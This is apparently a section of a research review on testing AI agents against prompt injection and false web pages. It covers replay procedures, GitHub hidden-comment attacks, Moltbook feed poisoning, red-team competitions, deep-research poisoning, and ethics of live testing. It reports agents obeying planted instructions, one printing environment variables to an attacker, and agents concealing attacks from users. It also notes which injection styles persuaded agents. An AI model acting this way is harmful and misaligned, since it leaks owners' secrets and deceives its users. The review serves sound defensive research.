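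In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defended applications, the defence diverted the attack to an isolated copy, where it succeeded. A test of how well agents resist attacks could use a similar setup, with an imitation bank or mail server that accepts whatever the agent sends. Researchers could then see whether the agent completes the harmful action instead of having to guess. ARTEX also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, so fake credentials can fool at least one agent.

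In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) made agents the victims. They asked six models to solve 11 web security puzzles, each solved by finding a hidden string called a flag. They then gave the strongest models the same puzzles with traps added, such as false flags and misleading hints. The honeytokens only recorded which traps an agent fell for, unlike the router and decoys in Roh's study, which protected an application. A separate browser check confirmed that each trap was present on the page.

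Models that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns when there were traps. Some models failed puzzles they had solved without traps, while others were largely unaffected. Golinelli and colleagues controlled for skill by measuring the effect of traps only on puzzles that a model could solve without them. A test of injections needs a similar check, because a model that can't use its email tool will never leak a key by email. However, the researchers wrote the traps themselves and kept them fixed, so the study provides little evidence about live attackers.

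No published study seems to have built a client honeypot of AI agents that run different models and visit live attacks together. The attackers in Shapira and colleagues' live test improvised against each agent separately, and the agents in the MissClaw experiments all ran the same model.

The first such honeypot would probably record very few failures. At a compliance rate of 1.1%, the highest that Khodayari and Acharya found when pages kept their structure, 100 visits to injected pages would produce about one failure, such as a leaked key, and two models could easily both finish with none. Roh and colleagues had the same problem when ARTEX stopped breaking into the real applications, because they couldn't tell from a score of zero which of two defences was better. They also recorded how many requests the attacker made before the router caught it and how many of those carried an attack. A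 researcher testing victim agents could record whether the model opened the attacker's link, looked for the key without sending it, or warned its user about the page.

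## Replaying captured attacks under controlled conditions

A live attack may disappear before it has caused enough failures to compare two models. With a saved copy, a researcher can give the same attack to as many agents as needed, change one part of the setup at a time, and make sure nothing reaches the attacker. But the agents in a replay have no real user, and the model that read the original attack may no longer be available.

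### The procedure

Suppose one agent runs model A and another runs model B. Both read the same malicious web page, but only the agent running A sends out its owner's access key. To find out whether the difference in models caused this, a researcher could replay the page to both models under controlled conditions.

1. Save everything the agents would have received. For a web page, this means the server's full response, including the headers, and the page as a browser renders it. For a forum, it means the whole list of posts that the agent's request returned. For GitHub, it means the raw text, because the displayed page omits hidden comments.
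2. Disarm the attack without rewriting it. An obviously fake address in place of the attacker's could tell the model that it is in a test. It is safer to leave the text alone and have the test network redirect every request to a local server.
3. Give every agent the same task, ideally the one the original agents were doing.
4. Make a clean copy of the page that lacks only the injected text. If an agent takes the same action after reading the clean copy, the attack probably didn't cause it.
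5. Change one factor at a time, such as the model, the harness or the page format.
6. Run each combination several times.
7. Score compliance, refusal and technical failure separately.

Saving the page quickly is useful because attacks can disappear. When Khodayari and Acharya revisited their pages in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, roughly a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone. Nakibly and Babo had to rebuild nine of their 43 GitHub attacks from the title and the hidden text, because the attacks' authors or the projects had since deleted or edited the originals.

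The researcher should also check the log of the model's input to confirm that the attack reached the model. A browser check like the one Golinelli and colleagues used shows only that the attack text is on the page.

Repeated runs matter because even a strong attack doesn't work every time. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked at least half of the time when the organisers reran them on the same model. If an attack works half of the time, running it five times instead of once reduces the chance of missing the weakness from 50% to about 3%.

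A model that did not obey an attack may have completed its task and ignored the attack, refused to do anything, tried to obey and failed, or crashed, so scoring should distinguish these outcomes. A separate column should record whether the model pointed out the attack, since a model can warn its user about an instruction and then follow it.

### Web injections in four page formats

Khodayari and Acharya randomly drew 100 distinct injections from their collection, each with a page on which it had appeared. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, running each combination once for a total of 5,200 runs. They read all the responses themselves.

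| Format | What the model received | Complied | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's text without its markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and scripts | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The server's reply, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The difference probably arises because plain text removes the signs that somebody hid the instruction. The HTML given to the model shows that a sentence is inside a comment or has a font size of zero. Once the harness strips the markup, the same sentence looks like part of the article.

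Technical failures make some models look more resistant than they are. Some HTML pages and raw responses were too long for a model to take in, so the model produced nothing usable. A researcher who counted only compliance would have scored these runs as resistance.

The failures don't explain the whole gap between formats. About 335 of the 1,300 runs with raw responses failed. Even if those runs had instead complied 8% of the time, the average for small models reading plain text, the overall compliance rate for raw responses would be only about 2.3%.

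Compliance also varied by model, from 4.2% of runs for the three small models to 1.2% for the three large open models and 0.6% for the five medium-sized models. The two closed models also complied in 0.6% of runs. Based on the published percentages, small models account for about 26 of the roughly 30 cases where a model complied when the page was not presented as plain text. For medium-sized and closed models, a harness that preserved the page's structure removed nearly all the risk from these attacks.

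Closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and small models in 4.8%. Six times, a model recognised the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German. In about 70% of all runs, the model did not comply, comment on the attack or crash. It may have ignored the injection or never received it. Many web injections are in HTTP headers, which aren't part of the page's text or HTML, and Khodayari and Acharya don't report how many of the 100 injections remained after each conversion. If some were lost in the conversion to plain text, models complied in more than 3.9% of the plain-text runs in which they received the attack.

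These results suggest that page format could explain why two products differ in the field. If A's harness converts pages to plain text and B's uses snapshots, A could fail more than three times as often even if both ran the same model. Researchers could test this by replaying the page to both models in both formats, which would separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

The study has no clean copies, and it tested agents only on summarising. An agent filling in a form or buying something has more ways to do harm and may also be more likely to treat text on the page as instructions.

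### GitHub attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo gave each of their 43 attacks to five models twice, once as the raw text and once, as a control, without the hidden comments. Each model acted as the kind of agent that the attacker had targeted, such as one that labels new issues. It had four tools, including a command line and a way to post comments. The tools were imitations that recorded the model's calls but did not execute them.

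GPT-5.6 Terra first judged whether each response complied with the attack. The researchers then checked every response it had marked as compliant and searched the rest for the attackers' commands, addresses and labels. They counted an action as compliance only if the tested model did not take it when the comments were absent. This excluded actions an agent might take anyway, such as listing a directory.

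| Model | Complied | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed 19% of the attacks. In one case it contacted the attacker's address and printed the environment variables, where automated workflows often keep passwords. In four others it applied the labels the attacker wanted. Projects tend to choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue, so Luna's result may be the most relevant for this kind of work.

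Luna had also screened the GitHub text for the census and flagged all 43 of these items as possible injections. A model can evidently recognise an attack when asked to look for one and still obey the same text during another task.

The sample is small, and eleven of the attacks were copies of a single bait issue, none of which Luna obeyed. Counting those as one attack raises Luna's compliance rate to 8 of 33, or 24%. For the models that never complied, 33 attacks without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. When Luna is compared with any one of these models, eight attacks succeeded only against Luna and none succeeded only against the other model, so the exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.008. This narrowly misses the 0.005 threshold that Holm's correction sets for ten pairwise comparisons among five models, though it would be convincing for a single comparison planned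 in advance.

The four models with no failures behaved very differently. Terra usually did its task without mentioning the attack. Sonnet often did the task and warned about the hidden text, while Opus gave no answer to about half of the items. That could have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a project's agent from working. The hidden text wasn't the only cause, since Opus still gave no answer to six items in the control, where the researchers had removed the text.

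No model complied once the comments were removed. This was almost inevitable, because the comments contained the attacks, but it confirms that filtering out hidden comments would have stopped all 43. Such a filter would also remove the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents.

### Test posts in a copied Moltbook feed

Zenity Labs used a partial replay to choose the posts for its campaign on Moltbook. The researchers saved the forum's response to a request for new posts, put the copy on their own server and replaced one post with a draft. They then changed their test agents' settings so that the agents fetched the edited copy instead of the real list. The replay was only partial because the attack was new, although the posts around it were genuine.

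The agents ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The researchers recorded whether each agent ignored the draft, voted on it, commented or followed its link. The agents mostly ignored simple injections, and they skipped or even downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts in languages other than English also did worse. The successful drafts told a story, such as the results of an audit, or ended with an open question. Posts about agents' settings and recurring checks also did well, perhaps because those words appeared in the agents' instructions.

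Zenity Labs gives no counts for the styles of post or for the models, so its results can suggest ideas about what persuades agents but can't be used to rank GPT-5.2 against Claude.

The live campaign doesn't show whether stories work better than crude injections, because the researchers mainly published the styles that had done well in the laboratory. The exception was their handwritten first post, which resembled an injection and still brought some visits. Those visits are consistent with the laboratory result. If 1% of agents follow a crude injection, a handful of test agents will probably all ignore it, while a forum with hundreds of active agents will produce several visits. The researchers could have tested the difference in the field by publishing equal numbers of both kinds at random times.

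### What a replay loses

A saved page or feed preserves the text of an attack but not the events around it. On the live forum, other agents may have replied with warnings, or the attacker may have answered questions and built up trust over several days. The agent may also have remembered an earlier post by the same account. A researcher can restore some of this by saving the replies and giving the test agent a similar memory, but an owner's months of private messages are rarely available.

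Real permissions are also hard to reproduce. Nakibly and Babo gave every agent a command line, which some of the targeted agents may not have had. That could make an attack look more dangerous than it was. But they recorded only the model's first response, so an attack that needed several steps could not finish. Simulated tools that return believable results would let the later steps happen.

The model may have changed since the attack. The oldest of the 43 GitHub attacks dates from October 2025, while the models in the replay were the newest available about a year later. Their resistance is weak evidence of how an agent would have responded at the time of the attack. Researchers who expect to need that information should replay the attack immediately and record the exact model version, because providers withdraw old models.

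An attack can also become familiar, because providers may add it to their filters or training data once security companies have published the text. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the tests to distinguish between them. To check for familiarity, a researcher can reword the attack without changing what it asks for. If A resists the published version but obeys the reworded one, its resistance probably depends on the wording.

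Models may also detect that they are being tested, especially if the page is a year old and the tools return nothing. A clean copy of the page won't reveal this, because detecting the test shouldn't change a model's behaviour when there is no attack.

### When field and replay results disagree

A replay can help explain a field failure only if it reproduces the failure at least sometimes. If neither model obeys the attack in the replay, the replay doesn't explain why A obeyed it in the field. The following table assumes that both models ran in the same harness with the same permissions during the replay.

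| Field result | Replay result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A fails more | A fails more | The model accounts for at least part of the gap |
| A fails more | Both fail about equally | The harness, permissions, users or exposure caused the gap |
| A fails more | Neither fails | Unknown: the replay lost something important, or the models have changed |
| No clear difference | A fails more | The models differ, but something in the field hid it, or there were too few exposures |
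| A fails more | B fails more | The order depends on the conditions |

In the last case, the researcher can restore the field conditions one at a time, starting with each product's own harness, until the order reverses. The last condition restored is then the most likely cause. The field record and the replay may also have involved different versions of the model, which could explain why Gemini obeyed the Nx prompt in every rerun but refused it on a victim's machine.

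It helps to check that the two results really disagree before looking for a cause. Suppose the field data put A 16 percentage points above B with a standard error of 3.3, and the replay puts A 5 points above B with a standard error of 2. The two gaps differ by 11 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(3.3² + 2²), or about 3.9. The 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 19 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If both standard errors were twice as large, the interval would include zero, and chance could explain the difference.

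If a real disagreement remains between the field result and the replay, the researcher should rely on the field result for questions about the product, provided the exposure data are sound, and on the replay for questions about the model.

### Attackers who adapt: public competitions

A captured attack stays the same when an agent resists it, whereas a real attacker can reword it and try again. Public competitions pay people to break agents, which tests the agents against attackers who adapt. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026 had 464 participants, who attacked 13 models in simulated tasks. Participants could see the conversation before the point where their text would appear, and they knew which harmful action the agent had to take. They could revise the attack after each response and try again. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order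 for each participant, so that participants could not target one company because of its reputation.

An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message concealed the attack from the user. The success rates given earlier, such as 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are therefore lower than the rates at which the agents took the harmful action. Gemini took it in about 16% of attempts and concealed the attack in about half of those. Opus concealed the attack in about a quarter of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. Gemini was therefore about 8 times as likely as Opus to take the harmful action, but 17 times as likely to both take it and conceal the attack.

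Participants kept finding successful attacks on each model at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition. But attack success rates differed greatly between tasks, which a model's average doesn't show. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus over 37 scenarios, or about 325 per scenario. With evenly spread attempts and a 0.5% chance of success for each, about 7 scenarios would have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none.

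The competition also shows that the results of a replay depend on which model the captured attacks originally beat. When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had beaten Opus worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A replay of attacks that were only good enough to beat a weak model will therefore make all the strong models look safe. Most attacks that researchers find in public are probably of this kind.

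Percentages from replays and competitions aren't directly comparable. In a competition, each unsuccessful draft counts as an attempt, so a model with an attack success rate of 0.5% can still be one that a skilled person breaks in an afternoon. Participants also knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would. Most of the models ran with thinking switched off, which may have made them less resistant. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it.

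Newer models are harder to break, judging by Claude Fable 5.1's low failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. But the benchmark replays old attacks, and people attacking Fable directly might succeed more often. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in April, June, July and August 2026.

The IPI Black competition, which began in October 2026, is closer to a test of whole products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it uses the harnesses that companies run in production. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports prizes of $300,000 and new scenarios every week until November 2. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the models on the public platform have their guardrails on. The environments are still simulations, so the results will not include the effects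 of real owners and their permissions.

Researchers can combine the two methods by letting people adapt a captured attack. They might give ten skilled testers the original text and allow each tester 50 attempts against A and 50 against B. The models' names would be hidden, and half of the testers would start with A and half with B. Replaying the original text shows how the models respond to the attack that happened. The number of attempts before the first success shows how much work the attacker would have needed to break the model that resisted.

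## Comparing chatbots on false web pages

A web page can mislead an AI agent without giving it any instructions. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) gives the example of a site that sells airline tickets and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is false, an agent looking for cheap flights may spend its user's money there, and a filter that looks for hidden commands will find none.

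False pages can be useful for comparing chatbots because any chatbot with web search can find them. Most public comparisons record only the chatbot's answer, which depends on what the user asks, whether the search returns the false page, and what the model does with the page.

### One invented article about hot dogs

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. The article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it,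 and Gizmodo comments that Claude "was either more discerning or didn't catch on as quickly".

If Claude recognized that Germain's page was unreliable, it would probably resist the next false page too. But its search engine may just not have found the site yet, or Claude may have answered without searching. A few questions about one page can't show which explanation is right. A chatbot that retrieved the page for 30% of questions and repeated its false claims every time would still give no false answers to five questions 17% of the time.

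A researcher could learn more by putting a true but equally obscure fact on another new page of the same site. If Claude reports the true fact and not the hot dog ranking, its search can evidently reach the site. If it reports neither, the test doesn't measure its judgement. Giving Claude the page's address would ensure that it sees the page, but a model may trust a page more when the user supplies the link.

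Other web pages also affect a chatbot's answer. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article in which she ranked herself first, but the chatbot she tried still named Germain. He suspects this was because more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false.

When Gizmodo asked again later, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) gave the answer that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT also rejected the story. By then the web contained articles exposing the hoax, so these answers don't show that either model had become less likely to repeat false web pages. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police who hula-hoop, and the AI Overview repeated it when Scientific American's interviewer searched for it.

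### Separating retrieval from use

If a claim is so odd that no model would produce it by itself, the share of answers that repeat it is

P(repeated) = P(page retrieved) × P(repeated, given that the page was retrieved)

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured both parts for deep-research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a report. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software, to three open-source systems. For each system and topic, they chose the user-written page, often a Reddit thread, that the system had retrieved most frequently in ordinary runs. Whenever the system's search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to the search result, without putting anything false on the live web. The added words recommended something that doesn't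 exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Mentioned the invented name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mentioned it, among runs that retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the invented name in 30.7%, so it used the false claim in about half of the runs where it retrieved the page. STORM mentioned the name most often overall, but only because it retrieved the page more often. Among runs that retrieved the page, the two systems' rates of mentioning the name differed by 2 percentage points, and with so few runs the standard error of that difference is at least 6 points.

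OmniThink did better than STORM on both parts: it retrieved the page less often, and it mentioned the name less often when it had retrieved the page. If it had retrieved the page as often as STORM, it would have mentioned the name in about 29% of runs (76.2% × 37.8%). The difference in retrieval rates therefore explains roughly half of the 15-point gap between them.

All three systems ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences come from their harnesses. Co-STORM added every altered search result to its store of evidence. OmniThink kept only the three passages most similar to the section it was writing, which sometimes excluded the planted text.

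The rates among exposed runs aren't a perfectly fair comparison either. The altered page could differ from one system to the next, and the topic mattered a lot. STORM recommended the invented roadside-assistance service every time it came across it, but never recommended the invented cryptocurrency. Researchers should therefore standardise by topic, as they would for shell access.

The overall rate can change greatly even when the model responds to planted text in much the same way. In a second test, Co-STORM answered a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements. It received the planted text in only 21.5% of runs and recommended the invented compound in 10.0%. This overall rate was a third of the rate in the first test, but the rate among runs that received the planted text fell only from 50.6% to 46.5%.

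Commercial products also differ in the pages they use. In reports on the same 176 questions, user-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. A system may retrieve pages it doesn't cite, but a false Reddit comment would probably end up in Gemini's reports more often, even if both models were equally likely to accept it as true.

### When every model receives the false page

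Researchers can remove chance from retrieval by supplying the search results themselves. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top search results with pages promoting a product or service the attacker had chosen. The table shows how often five of the models recommended it.

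| Model | Hidden instruction in one page | Three separate sources that agree | Official-looking source and two pages citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini almost never followed the hidden instruction but often accepted false evidence. A chatbot that resists prompt injection may therefore still accept false claims.

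In a separate test of Gemini 3 Flash, the attack worked 39% of the time with one false source, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three. Adding copies of a single official-looking source made little difference.

The two most robust models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, and Chen, Ren and colleagues think it relied more on knowledge from its training.

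Prior knowledge helps chatbots less when the subject is new. When the researchers asked about add-ons for OpenClaw and planted three sources praising a fake add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude refused all ten times. But with genuine search results, Claude also denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or its add-ons were real. Claude would have scored perfectly on a test with only false pages because it rejected nearly everything on the subject.

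Whether a model repeats a false page also depends on the other evidence it receives. In each of 60 cases, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models a single false document and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models passed it on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the time. When they also received a fact-check and a warning about the source, the rate fell to 10% or less for all but one model. A model may therefore do badly in a test on the live web only because nobody has published a correction.

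### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network produces 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, and the nonprofit suspects that the content is meant for AI models. It calls the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with claims so that language models will absorb and repeat them.

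In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, audited ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the Moscow-based network's claims about a third of the time (*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a rate of only 5%.

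| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published or tested | Published March 6, 2025 | Tested April 22, 2025 |
| Chatbots | Ten, with results not given by name | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each raised in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard |
| Answers per question from each chatbot | One | Eight, from two cities |
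| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a note of caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 of 450 (33.6%) | 21 of 416 (5.0%) |

The questions are probably the largest difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts, 150 in all, imitated a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. The published totals don't show how many of the 151 failures came from these prompts, and nearly all of them could have. At least some came from other questions. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although he hadn't, and four repeated a false story when asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

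Alyukov and colleagues changed the first of those questions to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. The new wording no longer implies that the story is true, and asking for sources may encourage a chatbot to check it. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study, records no links to Pravda sites in the 32 answers to this question.

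NewsGuard tested more chatbots but asked each question only once, so it couldn't measure how much a chatbot's answers vary. Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions and found that, for three of their four chatbots, answers to the same question disagreed only 3–4% of the time. Because the repeated answers add little information, the 416 answers count for closer to 52, one for each combination of chatbot and question.

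The results also differ because the studies score answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for confusing repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's own rules, an answer that called the claim misinformation counted as a debunk, but one that repeated the claim and urged caution counted as a failure. The other study's yes-or-no scoring could record some cautious answers as safe. It also has no separate category for refusals to answer, which made up 18% of NewsGuard's results.

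The second test also came about six weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then, companies might have blocked some of the sites, and chatbots might have found articles debunking the claims. Neither figure is a general failure rate for chatbots.

### Flooded searches or missing coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. But all 34 answers with Pravda links were to questions about obscure claims, and none were among the 96 answers about widely covered claims. This supports their explanation, although the 96 answers came from only three questions.

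It does not rule out deliberate manipulation, because a campaign that floods search results would also work best on topics nobody else has written about. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody could target data voids on purpose, but point out that Pravda copies stories indiscriminately and doesn't concentrate on neglected topics. Their test also can't detect a false claim that a model learned in training and repeats without a link. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Pravda articles are in the Common Crawl archive and that language models show signs of having absorbed them.

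The study's results for individual chatbots show that linking to a site is a poor indicator of whether a chatbot repeats false claims. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, but rarely confirmed a false claim. Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed false claims. Copilot would therefore rank last if researchers counted links, but Gemini would rank last if they counted false answers. Gemini may have used pages it didn't list or made the answers up.

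NewsGuard doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the study. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit and now works for the security company Alethea, has since repeated the audit's figure unchanged. In November 2025, UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally retested two claims from NewsGuard's audit on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots dismissed them as false.

### Later audits

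NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false news claims from many sources. In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten chatbots had repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to companies making chatbots decline fewer questions and giving them web search. A refusal doesn't count as repeating a claim, so a chatbot that answers more questions can score worse even if it is no worse at recognizing false claims.

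This was the first of these audits to give results for each chatbot by name. According to Euronews (2025), Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers, Gemini in 17% and ChatGPT in 40%. Gemini did much better than ChatGPT here, but it was the worst of four chatbots in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. The percentages would fit about 30 answers per chatbot. In that case, Claude would have failed three times and Gemini five, a difference that chance could easily produce. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives an average of just over 28% in January 2026, for 11 chatbots and ten claims.

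The most recent comparison is more favourable to the chatbots. In July 2026, researchers from NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). They asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

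NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on one story because it presented the claim as a magazine's reporting and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

These figures don't prove that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, in which they debunked the false claims in 48% of answers. NPR left out the malign prompts. If the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit had debunked nothing in response to those prompts, their debunk rate on the other two kinds would have been 72%, almost the same as NPR's. The claims and the selection of chatbots also differed.

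NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. By a similar standard, under which an AI answer failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often. The summaries' failure rates are hard to compare with one another because they cover different sets of questions. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing's for fewer than half.

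One of NPR's results suggests that retrieval contributed to the failures. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, but it may also have cited them because fewer reliable sources had covered those stories.

Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That objection matters for estimating how often users get false answers, but it matters less for comparing chatbots, since every chatbot got the same questions. NewsGuard staff entered the questions by hand in the products people use. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead tested models through developer interfaces, which drew complaints from companies. Google said these interfaces weren't representative of how most people use its AI.

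### An invented eye disease

Bixonimania is an eye disease that researchers made up to see whether AI models would treat it as real. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates its first traces to two blog posts on March 15, 2024. Two fake preprints (research papers posted before peer review) followed on April 26 and May 6. Their lead author was invented, and their acknowledgments included thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", so a careful reader could tell that something was wrong.

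Smithsonian Magazine reports that Microsoft's Copilot was already describing the disease in April 2024. The preprints can't have been the source unless that was in the last few days of the month, so Copilot probably relied on the blog posts. If so, its answer isn't evidence of whether it could spot a fake paper. Even a chatbot that found the preprints might have received only a title and a short extract, without the reference to Starfleet.

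*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, published a paper that cited the preprints as genuine, then retracted it after the hoax came to light. A chatbot that repeated the false claim before the retraction could draw on a more credible source than Copilot could in April 2024.

Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article, and the preprint server has removed both papers. A chatbot that calls the disease fake today may simply have found the correction. A fair comparison would need answers and search results saved before anyone exposed the hoax.

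## Ethical and legal limits on testing live agents

False web pages can mislead people as well as chatbots. The bixonimania hoax, for example, ended up in a medical journal. A test that reaches AI agents can do more damage, because an agent may act on what it reads by spending its owner's money, sending email or deleting files. The owner usually doesn't know about the test.

The risk depends mostly on how far the researcher intervenes. The table lists five designs, starting with the least intrusive.

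| Design | Who could be hurt | Who could consent | Approval and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public records | Owners and victims whose details appear in them | The platform, or in practice nobody | Check with an ethics board; remove names and secrets |
| Replaying attacks offline | Almost nobody, unless an agent gets out | The researcher, within the model provider's terms | Imitation tools and no route to the internet |
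| Sending one's own agents to live attacks | Anyone the agents contact | The researcher, but not the bystanders | Ethics advice, a proxy that stops harmful actions, and a person on call |
| Planting harmless test content | Owners whose agents read it, and the platform | Volunteers, or the platform on its users' behalf | Full ethics review, the platform's permission and a notice to owners afterwards |
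| Planting harmful content | Owners and everyone their agents can reach | Only volunteers whose agents hold fake data | No board should approve it for strangers' agents |

A study should use the first design in the table that can answer its question. A replay is enough to find out whether two models respond differently to a captured attack, and posting the attack on a live forum would put owners at risk for no benefit. Planting an attack becomes tempting when researchers want to study owners' real setups, which a laboratory can't reproduce.

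An ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board, reviews research on people before it starts. US federal rules require this review for government-funded research. Much of the work on live agents comes from security companies that pay for their own studies, so they can usually skip the review.

A single investigation can fall into more than one category. Wiz first looked at data that Moltbook had left exposed, then changed a live post that real agents might read, to prove that it could.

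### Four principles for computer research

The best-known guidelines for this kind of work are in *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. They adapt the Belmont Report, the 1979 guidelines for American medical and behavioural research, and add a fourth principle to Belmont's three. Under the Menlo guidelines, researchers should consider whether a study could harm anyone, not only whether it has human subjects. An AI agent isn't a human subject, but testing it could lose its owner money or expose the owner's secrets.

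Respect for Persons means that people take part voluntarily, after learning what the study involves and what could go wrong. It also protects people whom the research affects but does not target. An owner does not consent to a study when their agent opens a researcher's link.

Researchers often can't identify an agent's owner to ask for consent. In that case, they can ask an ethics board to waive the requirement. *The Menlo Report* lists four conditions from the US rules: the study poses minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and people learn about the study afterwards where appropriate. A later revision of the rules added that a study can't use identifiable data if it could be done without it. A platform may sometimes be able to consent for its users.

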